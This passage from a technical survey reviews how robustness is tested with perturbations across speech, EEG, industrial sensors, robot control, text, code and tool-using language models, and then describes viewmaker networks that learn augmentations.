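| None | 4.1% | 19.9% | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| Reverberation | 9.5% | 31.9% | 15.5% | 45.3% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% | 13.5% | 33.7% |
| Landline compression | 10.4% | 20.5% | 6.7% | 29.1% |
| Mobile compression | 5.2% | 22.9% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Noisy pauses | 6.7% | 87.6% | 10.0% | 138.7% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% | 13.6% | 52.0% |

Noisy pauses hardly change the error rate on English read aloud but more than quadruple it on English conversation, even though they remove none of the speech. The error rate can exceed 100% because some systems write down words that nobody spoke, and a few such systems could dominate the average. But Gemini 3 Pro, with an error rate of only 3.8% on clean read speech, also reached 61.2% on conversations with noisy pauses. Noisy pauses added 119 points to the error rate for Japanese conversation but only 10 for Chinese.

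Human listeners had an error rate of 4.7% on samples from WildASR, so most of the speech remains intelligible. This rate is an average across the benchmark, which also includes accents, children's speech and unfinished sentences, so some conditions may be harder for people than others.

Average error also hides how failures begin. As reverberation increased, the overall error of one model, Qwen2-Audio, rose gradually, but its error on the worst tenth of recordings rose much faster. Tay and colleagues suggest setting a limit at the reverberation level where this second error starts to rise sharply, beyond which a voice assistant might decline to transcribe.

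They also tested whether generated speech could replace real recordings. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on children's speech from a voice generator but 21.7% on real children's speech. The generator reproduced the pitch of a child's voice but left out the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, so a test based on generated speech would have missed most of the difficulty.

### Brain recordings and other time series

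An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A common task is to classify each 30 seconds of a night's recording as one of five sleep stages. Few people can judge by eye whether a change to such a signal preserves its label, so an automated search for suitable operations is attractive.

Rommel, Moreau and colleagues (2021), in *CADDA*, tried operations based on how EEG signals arise. One reverses the recording in time, because sleep stages depend largely on the mix of slow and fast waves, which is the same in both directions. Another flips the sign of every reading, because the sign depends on the direction charge flows through brain tissue. A third shifts all frequencies slightly, because the same type of wave is a little faster in some people than in others.

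When training data was extremely scarce, the best operations improved performance by up to 20% on one sleep dataset and 60% on another. They included time reversal, which would ruin speech. Time masking, one of the most useful operations for speech, hardly helped.

Time reversal isn't perfectly safe for sleep data either. One sign of stage N2 is the K-complex, a large, asymmetric wave whose shape is reversed when the recording is. Masking can erase the K-complex completely, but masking a few seconds does little harm in a stage defined by a steady rhythm. The best operation may therefore depend on the class.

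To test this, the researchers trained a network on only 350 stretches of sleep. They switched off random electrodes for the waking and deep-sleep classes and flipped the sign of the signal for the other three. This worked better than applying either operation to every class. But an automatic search for a separate policy per class did no better than a search for one shared policy, probably because there were far more possibilities to search. With AutoAugment's settings, there would be about 10³² possibilities for one policy and about 10¹⁶² for five.

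Class-specific operations carry another risk. If only waking and deep-sleep examples have dead electrodes, a network could learn to treat a dead electrode as a sign of those classes, even though electrodes in actual use fail in every stage of sleep.

*Data augmentation for learning predictive models on EEG* (Rommel, Paillard and colleagues, 2022), a larger comparison from the same group, covered 13 augmentations and two tasks. The second task was to tell whether a person was imagining moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Suitable augmentations raised accuracy by up to 45% when data was scarce, but no single augmentation was best for both tasks.

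Whether a perturbation is suitable can depend on the task. Swapping the left and right electrodes in a brain recording is plausible for sleep, which involves both halves of the brain, and for imagined tongue movements. But it can make an imagined left-hand movement look like a right-hand one, just as mirroring a road sign with an arrow on it can change the sign's meaning.

Severity also needs separate calibration. EEG waves get weaker as their frequency rises, so noise of equal strength at every frequency hides the fast waves first. Noise above about a fifth of the signal's standard deviation always harmed training.

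Noise can make a healthy heart recording look diseased, which is worse than losing detail. *AimTS* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of jitter, which adds small random changes to each reading. Jitter leaves a recording of body movement recognisable, but it can turn one of the waves in a heart recording upside down, which is a sign of a heart attack.

AimTS pretrains one model on many kinds of time series, so its developers cannot check every operation on every dataset. They instead apply several operations to each series and average the resulting internal representations, on the assumption that most of the operations preserve the meaning. After fine-tuning, the model reached average accuracies of 87.0% on 128 datasets with one variable and 78.0% on 30 datasets with several. Part of this may come from a second component, which also trains on line charts of the data. (Tamkin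 and colleagues instead let viewmaker networks learn the perturbations for speech and wearable sensors.)

In a test, such averaging offers no protection, and a jittered heart recording with the wrong label still counts as a model error.

### Forecasting with faulty sensors

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a benchmark based on studies of how industrial sensors fail. It covers air pollution, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic. Each model receives 96 hours of readings and predicts the next 6 or 96 hours. The benchmark corrupts the readings with one of eight faults, at a severity from 0 to 1.

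| Group | Fault | At severity 0 | At severity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | No offset | Offset of 0.75 standard deviations |
| Value | Attenuation | Full signal | Signal shrinks to a quarter |
| Value | Noise | None | Standard deviation equal to the signal's |
| Value | Spike | None | One jump of 7.5 standard deviations per sensor |
| Timing | Stretching | Normal speed | Half the window stretched fivefold |
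| Timing | Compression | Normal speed | Half the window squeezed to a tenth |
| Availability | Stuck sensor | Normal readings | One reading repeated throughout |
| Availability | Missing data | No gap | Half the window missing |

Missing data affects all sensors at once. The other faults affect more sensors as severity rises, up to half of those eligible.

The benchmark corrupts only the model's input and leaves the forecast target unchanged. Suppose a turbine's power sensor sticks at 800 kilowatts while the real output falls to 300. An operator still wants a forecast of the real output, so a model that predicts 800 is wrong. If the fault also changed the target, the model would score well for predicting the broken reading.

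For each fault p, *degradation* is the ratio of a model's mean squared error with the fault to its error without it, and the headline score uses the worst of the eight faults:

$$D_p = \frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad D_{\text{worst}} = \max_p D_p$$

Each D_p averages over severities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. As with the relative mCE, a model can have a worse ratio than another and still make smaller errors, so Windmann and colleagues also report the clean error and the worst error during faults.

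On the traffic data, repeating the previous day's values gives a worst degradation of only 1.21, but its error on clean data is 1.27, compared with 0.45 for PatchTST, the most accurate model. PatchTST had the second-largest degradation. ModernTCN was less accurate than PatchTST on clean data but made smaller errors when the two were compared under their respective worst faults. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model that forecasts without training on the dataset, had the largest degradation on both the traffic and transformer data.

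The most harmful fault depended on the task. Value faults, especially noise, did the most harm for air pollution and wind power, where the model predicts one quantity. Stuck sensors and missing data generally did more harm for traffic and the electrical transformer, where the model predicts every sensor's readings. When the researchers had the models predict only the transformer's oil temperature 96 hours ahead, value faults became the worst for all seven models. Changing what a model predicts can therefore change which perturbation matters most, even on the same data.

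The benchmark provides seven faults for training that are similar but not identical to the eight in its test. Training on them consistently reduced degradation on the traffic data, but on the air pollution and wind power data it reduced degradation in some runs and increased it in others. Training on worst-case changes to the input, a method from image research, reduced degradation for air pollution and wind power but increased it for traffic.

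Using the same severity scale for all the datasets makes their results easier to compare, but a given severity may not be equally realistic for each one. Windmann and colleagues chose the scale's endpoints as standard stress levels, not from records of how often real sensors fail that badly. The strongest noise is about five times the level that always harmed EEG training. An engineer choosing a model for one turbine should replace the endpoints with values from that turbine's fault records, which the benchmark's settings allow.

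### Robots

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model chooses its movements from camera images, a written instruction and readings of its own position. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) perturbs each part of this process with its own set of operations. Seven models attempted 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, under 22 perturbations at three severities. Each task had five random starting points, so each model made 13,200 perturbed attempts.

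| Where the perturbation enters | Operations | Share of clean success kept |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Noise, two blurs, compression, brightness, shadow, splashes, hidden areas, camera shake, moved camera | 55.4% |
| Instructions | Paraphrase, missing details, irrelevant clauses, typing errors | 56.4% |
| Position readings | Noise in the joints or the gripper's position, missing readings | 54.0% |
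| Movement commands | Inaccurate, delayed or dropped commands | 60.8% |
| Surroundings | Changed weight and friction, extra objects | 73.8% |

The models completed between 79% and 97% of the tasks without perturbation and between 40% and 63% with it. Hiding part of the camera view lowered success the most, to 33% of the unperturbed rate on average. Noise in the gripper's position lowered it to 39%, and delayed commands to 48%.

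The averages hide large differences between models. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2% of its success rate on unperturbed inputs, while the best model kept 69%. A benchmark that perturbed only the images would have missed another large difference. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5% to 0.5%, while five of the other six models kept at least 60% of theirs.

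Chen and colleagues also checked whether success fell as severity rose. With delayed commands, it did for every model. But for π0.5, a leading model, 9 of the 22 perturbations had at least one step up in severity where success rose. Many of these rises are small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 200 attempts. However, with one, three and five extra objects in the scene, π0.5 succeeded 75.5%, 82% and 93% of the time, and six of the seven models did better with five extra objects than with one. The number of objects therefore doesn't work as a measure of difficulty for this perturbation.

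The scale for missing position readings has a different flaw, because the simulator changes how it fills the gaps after level 1. At level 1 it drops 10% of the readings and repeats the previous value. At levels 2 and 3 it drops 50% and 100% and substitutes zeros. TBD-VLA's success rate was 68% at level 1, 39.5% at level 2 and 0.5% at level 3. The fall between levels 1 and 2 could come from the greater number of missing readings, the zeros, or both.

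Even at their mildest levels, image compression, joint noise and dropped commands each lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to between 73% and 76%, though they have little in common. The model may be fragile in many ways, or the perturbed runs may differ from the clean ones in some respect besides the perturbation. Running every operation at zero strength would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does this, comparisons between perturbations are more reliable than the measured drops from the clean runs.

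### Old operations and new ones

Some operations moved from images with little change, while researchers derived others from the behaviour of the signal or its equipment.

| Data | Carried over from images | Based on the signal or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Noise, masking, mild stretching | Reverberation, distant microphones, telephone compression, clipping, noisy pauses |
| Brain recordings | Noise, masking, reversal | Sign changes, frequency shifts, dead or swapped electrodes |
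| Industrial sensors | Noise, gaps, weaker signals | Drift, spikes, stuck readings, timing errors |
| Robots | Most camera operations | Faulty position readings, delayed or dropped commands |

Whether a perturbation is also used on images is a poor guide to how much weakness it exposes in other data. Noisy pauses, which have no standard image counterpart, were the hardest condition for conversational speech. But plain noise was the worst fault for wind power, and hiding part of the view was the worst perturbation for robots, and both are also used on images.

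Even a perturbation that works on several kinds of data has to be adapted to the device that produces the data. Masking, for example, needs a value to fill the gap, and the realistic value depends on how the device fails. SpecAugment uses the spectrogram's average, which is convenient for training, but a dropped call produces silence, a stuck thermometer repeats its last reading, and a disconnected joint sensor may report zero. A model may recognise silence or a zero as a fault, but a repeated temperature looks like a normal reading.

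## What works on text, code and tool use

Even the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character, which a reader can see, whereas the pixels in a photograph can change slightly in brightness without anyone noticing. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so evaluators need another rule for deciding which changes are fair.

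The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The table lists some example edits from *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025), along with a typing error that is not from the paper.

| Edit | Result | Original words affected | Did he like the cake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | John said he did not like the cake she baked. | 0 | No |
| Typo | John said he did not like the caek she baked. | 1 | No |
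| Synonym | John said he did not enjoy the cake she baked. | 1 | No |
| Paraphrase by a language model | John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made. | 5 | No |
| Dropped "not" | John said he liked the cake she baked. | 3 | Yes |

Dropping "not" reverses the answer, although it changes fewer words than the paraphrase, which changes half of them and keeps the answer. A one-letter typo can also reverse it, by turning "did not like" into "did now like". Whether a change keeps the right answer also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which keeps the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

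The gaps between possible texts also limit how precisely an evaluator can measure robustness. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) reword a programming task's description and sort the new versions by their distance from the original. They run a model on each in turn until its program behaves differently from the one it wrote for the original wording. They then record the distances of this first failure and the last success before it. Suppose the three closest versions are at distances 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, and the model first fails on the third. No further test can narrow the gap between 0.05 and 0.11 because there is no version in between, whereas with pixels the evaluator could keep trying smaller steps.

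Paul and colleagues tested older models, including Codex and Llama 2, and found them less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. They reworded tasks by replacing words with others that appear in similar contexts, so an instruction to replace a character in a string could become an instruction to replace a protagonist. They kept such versions because people also choose wrong words, but a model that responds sensibly to the changed instruction counts as failing.

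### How often automatic edits change the meaning

Much of the early work on text robustness used programs that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Morris and colleagues examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling". The classifier then labelled the review negative instead of positive, which was reasonable because the swaps had changed the review's meaning.

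People rated whether the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below 4, the score for "agree". Requiring closer synonyms, more similar sentences and approval from a grammar checker reduced TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

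This shows that the success rate depends heavily on how loosely the program defines a synonym. It doesn't prove that three quarters of the original successes were invalid, because stricter limits also exclude some good swaps. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often.

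Later studies mostly confirm that word-substitution attacks often change a sentence's meaning. For every attack tested in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers generally disagreed that the new words preserved the meaning. Some of these attacks use words that a language model predicts for a gap in the sentence, but a word can fit the gap and still change the meaning. For example, both "delicious" and "awful" fit "The soup was ___". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used methods produce many invalid substitutes, partly because methods based on a synonym dictionary ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses.

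*Double Perturbation* (2021) gives a more favourable result. It examined 100 sentences constructed by a search so that swapping in a synonym would change a model's answer. Human annotators judged that the swap left the sentiment unchanged in 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the constructed ones. Testing a sentiment classifier only requires the swap to preserve sentiment, which is easier than preserving full meaning. The lower figure for the constructed sentences suggests that a search for failures tends to find invalid cases, as searches over image operations could also do.

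The more typos a prompt contains, the less likely it is to remain a valid test. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added typos to 45 prompts at three rates. Two raters compared each result with the original, and a third settled disagreements. The prompts kept both their meaning and their key information in 88.3% of cases at the lowest rate, 76.7% at the middle rate and 63.3% at the highest, so more than a third of the prompts at the highest rate may be unfair tests. Romanou and colleagues report a much higher figure for Brittlebench, 99.8%, because their edits were milder and they required only that the prompt still contain what is needed for the answer.

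Liu and colleagues also combined typos with grammar that imitates a non-native writer's, such as missing articles and changed word order. They compared the drop from both changes with the sum of the separate drops:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{grammar}} + \Delta_{\text{typos}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

If the grammar changes lower the score by 3 points, the typos by 5 and the combination by 6, then δ is 2, and the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the separate drops. The combined drop was usually close to the sum or below it on tasks with fixed answers, but the pattern varied between models and scoring methods on open-ended tasks. The combination generally lowered scores more than either change alone, so a model that passes both tests separately may still fail when a real message contains both.

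### Hand-built families for text and code

Two tools from 2020 shaped how researchers build these tests. With CheckList, people write small tests that each cover one ability. For example, a test might check that changing a person's name in a review does not change the predicted sentiment. TextAttack is a software library that separates the edit, the limits on it and the search for failures, so researchers can vary one while holding the others fixed.

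ReCode brought this approach to programming in 2022, with edits to task descriptions, function names, code syntax and layout. Renaming a variable consistently throughout a program normally leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and running its tests helps confirm this. But the task description is ordinary language, so editing it carries the same risks as editing any other text.

Brittlebench tests newer models on a wider range of text changes. Romanou and colleagues sort the changes into four groups: word-level noise, such as typos and split words; padding with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines; added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrases. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

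| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by over 20 points but hardly affected the two commercial models. These figures overstate the typical effect, because they come from the worst change in each group.

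A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though some of these were only swaps between two nearly equal models. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.87 to 0.91 when the only change was extra spaces or split words, and 0.63 to 0.67 when it was quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance splits into two parts:

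$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

V_item reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and V_prompt reflects changes between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers four versions of each of two questions, and gets all four right for one question but only two right for the other. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the questions (V_item) and 0.125 from the wording (V_prompt), so wording accounts for two thirds.

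Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each prompt ran only once, so for models that choose words partly at random, some of this share is due to chance. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason before answering helped only slightly, cutting the average drop caused by the most harmful word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

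The *perturber* catalogue is even broader. Its 68 operations include typos, paraphrases, look-alike characters, changed date formats and reordered data fields. Tran marks some operations, such as instructions hidden in invisible characters, as unsuitable for robustness tests because they change the task.

Tran evaluated the tool rather than the models, using a language model to judge whether 313 original and altered texts had the same meaning. All the changes to formatting, writing conventions and padding passed, as did 74% of the word-level changes. Operations that Tran had marked unsuitable passed only 15% of the time, which suggests the judge can detect changes in meaning.

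Padding passed every check of meaning here, but it did the most damage to the small open models in Brittlebench. Changes to text that people consider trivial can be large for a language model, because it receives text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and extra spaces or quotation marks can change the whole sequence.

### Perturbations written by rules and by language models

Rules for altering text take little compute and give the same result every time, while language models can rewrite whole sentences. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two methods on systems that translate mathematical reasoning into the formal language of Lean, a proof checker. A translator should preserve mistakes in an argument so that checking can find them. Some translators instead turn a false step into a true formal statement, which Cornish and colleagues call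 silent correction.

GPT-5.2 made a small change to each of 12,784 correct steps to make it false. A second set was made with rules that change the last number in a step or swap an operator such as "+". If neither is possible, the rules add or remove a "not". Four specialised translators translated both sets, and a prover then tried to prove or refute each translation.

The two sets gave similar results. The share of translations with each outcome (proved, refuted, undecided or failed to translate) differed by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the four translators stayed the same. The exception was Goedel, the strongest at translating correct steps. On the three harder sets of problems, the prover could prove 9 to 11 percentage points more of Goedel's translations with the rule-made errors.

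Cornish and colleagues suggest that the rules make simpler errors, which a strong translator notices and corrects. It is also possible that some of the rule-made changes leave the statement true. In their own example, "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", and a faithful translation of that should be provable. Checking a sample of Goedel's extra proofs by hand would show which explanation accounts for most of the difference.

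These perturbations change the right answer, so the agreement may not extend to edits that should preserve it. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o's paraphrases barely hurt most models' performance, but rule-based typos did hurt it. Romanou and colleagues note that models may handle rewording well, or GPT-4o may make the questions easier by standardising their language. If the second explanation is right, a test based on model-written paraphrases would underestimate how difficult people's actual wording is for models.

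Language models can also be bad at producing realistic mistakes. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool-using systems, used GPT-5-mini for most of the rewriting but the older GPT-4o-mini for typos, because stronger models tended to refuse to add typos or silently corrected them. Rules are cheaper for typos and probably more reliable. Language models are more useful for paraphrases, which rules can rarely produce, but the results need a separate check that the meaning has been preserved.

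### Image-style augmentation for confidence estimates

RandAugment applies random image operations at a shared strength, and it needs few changes to work on text because word operations can replace the image operations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, used it to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. As in test-time augmentation, they give the model several altered copies of a question and take its most common answer. The confidence is the share of copies for which the model gives that answer, so four matching answers out of five mean a confidence of 80%.

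The *expected calibration error* measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right on 55% of the questions where its confidence is 80%, the gap for those questions is 25 percentage points. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of making altered copies of questions about common sense, law and school mathematics. The baseline, sampling, asks the unaltered question several times with some randomness in the answers. The searched policy is Text AutoAugment.

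| Method | Calibration error, three small open models | Calibration error, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no changes | 25.2 | 18.3 |
| Random word deletion | 21.2 | **15.1** |
| Synonym replacement | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| RandAugment | **20.1** | 16.3 |
| Searched policy | 23.7 | Not tested |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 47.1 | Not tested |

On the open models, RandAugment did better than the searched policy, much as simple random methods matched AutoAugment on images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RandAugment's greater variety, since the searched policy uses a fixed set of combinations. But randomly deleting words, an even simpler method, did better than RandAugment on the two closed models and almost as well on the open ones.

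RandAugment also needs tuning. Its settings for Qwen2 worked on the other two open models in five of six cases, but on mathematics they raised Llama 3's error to 15.6, above the 12.1 for plain sampling. Paraphrasing also failed worst on mathematics, with errors between 46 and 67 points. Even a slight change to a quantity or condition makes a different problem, but the published averages don't show how often paraphrasing did this.

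The confidence method can tolerate some such mistakes, because disagreement between copies correctly lowers confidence in a fragile answer. A robustness test can't tolerate them, so although the experiment shows that random combinations of operations can be useful on text, it doesn't show that they make a valid test.

### Whether the kind of perturbation matters

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it, and that different types of perturbation are "largely equivalent" sources of noise. If all harmless edits were equivalent in this way, evaluators could use whichever family is easiest to produce.

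One study tested nine models on six datasets, ranging from film review sentiment to graduate-level science. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset in 24 configurations, with paraphrases, different worked examples, random strings and other changes. The study counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

Accuracy and consistency are linked partly by arithmetic, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent a model would be if its errors fell at random. A model with 96% accuracy would then get all 24 versions of a question right only 0.96²⁴ = 38% of the time. On the film reviews, the real models were 95% to 97% accurate and consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions, so their errors were concentrated on the same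 difficult reviews, whatever the wording.

However, some models with similar accuracy differed a lot in consistency. On a reading test, the larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%, although their accuracy differed by only one point. Even on the easy film reviews, the models changed their answer at least once on 6% to 19% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are reliable enough to deploy on such tasks, but that rate of change would be too high for some uses.

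The claim that perturbation types are equivalent also conflicts with Brittlebench, in which Romanou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points from padding and none from paraphrases. However, they report the worst change in each group, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues looked at each setting's average effect. A small average effect across many models can also hide a large effect on one of them. An evaluator choosing among models could reasonably start with a mixed set of light edits, but someone deploying one model should test the types separately.

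Ashury-Tahan and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to closed models, stronger attacks or tool use.

### Perturbing tools and their results

A tool-using model reads a request, chooses a program such as a weather service, supplies its inputs and interprets the result. An evaluator can perturb any of these stages, and the effect depends heavily on which one.

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 short tasks with 22 perturbations based on documented failures in real software. The table shows accuracy without perturbation and the average drop, in points, for each group.

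| Condition | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 70.9% | 67.3% | 75.4% |
| Typos and paraphrases | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 15.7 | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| Misleading names or descriptions | 32.6 | 40.9 | 36.6 |
| An error after the first call | 27.6 | 29.3 | 37.7 |

The kinds of noise in most text benchmarks barely affected these models, but misleading names and descriptions reduced their successes by a third or more. In a typical failure, a model picked a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, although its description listed a higher cost. Some of these tests also give the correct tool a misleading description, so choosing another tool isn't always poor judgement.

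Larger models were not clearly more robust to misleading descriptions or errors. With so few tasks, each drop has a margin of error of about seven points, so the larger Qwen model's worse result on errors may be due to chance.

Training on some of these perturbations partly helped with others. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on tasks with perturbed text, extra tools and misleading descriptions, but no runtime errors. Runtime errors lowered its score by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the same model trained on clean tasks. It had apparently learned to keep trying, since it gave up without a second call in 34% of its failures on such errors, compared with 47% for the model trained on clean tasks.

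Accuracy on misleading descriptions improved more when the training set included them. It rose from 18.8% to 23.0% when training perturbed only text and the list of tools, and to 30.3% when a training set of the same size included misleading descriptions.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found a similar unevenness with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

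| What they perturbed | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | An unfamiliar name for a weather tool | 91.8% |
| The user's request | Missing or conflicting details | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool | A timeout or a partial result | 68.8% |
| The returned result | Missing or misleading values | 45.5% |

Changing names and descriptions did little harm here but a lot in AgentRobustBench, where the changes steered the model towards a wrong tool. Changes to the request did more harm here because they left out details or introduced contradictions, as well as rewording it. Labels such as "description" or "request" are therefore too broad to predict how hard a test will be.

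The score for returned results is low partly because some questions can't be answered from the altered output. The hardest type of perturbation deletes evidence from the tool's output, and the models succeeded on only 14.2% of these cases. A human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the mild cases examined, but in only 7 of the 20 most severe ones. Excluding this type would raise the average for returned results to about 56%, still the lowest of the four.

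These models succeeded on almost every unperturbed task but were still not robust to bad tool output. This is consistent with the result of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who studied edits that leave the question intact. High accuracy may indicate that a model will cope with rewording, but not that it will notice a missing value in a tool's output.

Perturbing two stages at once lowered success further. Across five pairs of perturbations at medium severity, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder perturbation in each pair alone. Searching over combinations, as TESTNAV does, could therefore be useful for agents, even though it had little advantage on text and code.

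The correct response to an error can also be unclear. AgentRobustBench gives a model full credit for calling the correct tool again after an error, even when the error is a permission denial. Zheng and colleagues classify a permission denial as a failure that a model should usually not retry. A model that stops and reports the denial would lose credit on the first benchmark for behaviour that the second one rewards.

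## Perturbation methods meant to work on any kind of data

Choosing safe operations for speech, brain recordings or tissue slides requires knowledge of the data, so some researchers have looked for perturbations that work without it. They mostly want them for contrastive pretraining, which depends heavily on augmentation. In the *i-Mix* experiments (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 reached 47.7% accuracy without augmentation and 93.5% with the usual image operations.

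### How a viewmaker network works

The viewmaker networks of Tamkin and colleagues learn the perturbation during pretraining. Two networks train together. The encoder turns inputs into internal representations, and the viewmaker produces the changes. For each input X:

1. The viewmaker takes X and some random noise δ, and outputs a change P with the same shape as X.
2. The program scales P to a fixed total size.
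3. It adds the scaled change to X. For images, it also cuts off values outside the valid range.
4. It repeats these steps with new noise to get a second, different copy.
5. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar representations. In alternating steps, the viewmaker learns to make this harder.

The scaling works as follows:

$$P' = \frac{\epsilon\, C W H}{\lVert P \rVert_1}\,P, \qquad X' = X + P'$$

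An image with C colour channels, width W and height H has CWH values. ‖P‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to those values, and ε is the *distortion budget*. After scaling, the average absolute change per value is exactly ε.

The viewmaker can spread this budget across the whole input or concentrate it in one part. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.05 allows a total change of about 154. That is enough to change every value by 0.05, or to turn a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white. Without a limit, the viewmaker could erase the input, and the encoder would learn nothing.

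### Results on images, speech and sensors

The table gives accuracy on some of the tasks that Tamkin and colleagues tried. As with CIFAR-10-Corners, they measured accuracy using a simple classifier on the frozen encoder. Where they tried several expert sets, the table gives accuracy for the best one.

| Task | Expert augmentations | Viewmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 86.2% | 84.5% |
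| Handwritten digits | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Bird species | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Spoken digits | 63.9% | 93.3% |
| Spoken commands (Google) | 31.9% | 47.4% |
| Speakers in LibriSpeech | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Speakers in VoxCeleb1 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 74.6% | 91.3% |

On images, the viewmaker came close to the expert set but did not match it overall. It did better than the expert set on five of twelve tasks, and on only three with a second pretraining method. Its training clearly matters, because random noise of the same total size gave only 52.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the viewmaker to crops and flips raised accuracy from 73.2% to 83.1%, but adding it to the full expert set hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

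The gains on speech are large partly because researchers had spent far less time on augmentations for speech than for images, so the existing methods were weaker. With a larger network and almost ten times as much speech, the lead on spoken digits shrank from 29 points to 8.

LibriSpeech, which was also used for pretraining, is the exception among the speech tasks. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that background noise or microphone type helps identify the speaker in LibriSpeech, and that the viewmaker removes these clues. The better result on VoxCeleb1, which was recorded elsewhere, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

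For the wearable sensors, the expert set consisted of spectrogram masks borrowed from speech (SpecAugment), rather than operations designed for body movement. The lead of about 17 points also comes from the best of five distortion budgets, chosen on the same data used to report accuracy. With the budget used for images, the lead was 12.8 points. Pretraining did help when labels were scarce. With labels from one of seven participants, accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 58.3% for a network trained on those labels alone.

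A viewmaker increases training time by about 50% and doubles the memory needed.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested robustness directly, on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

| Pretraining augmentations | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewmaker | 84.5% | 71.4% | 13.1 |
| Expert | 86.2% | 77.1% | 9.1 |
| Both | 86.3% | 79.8% | 6.5 |

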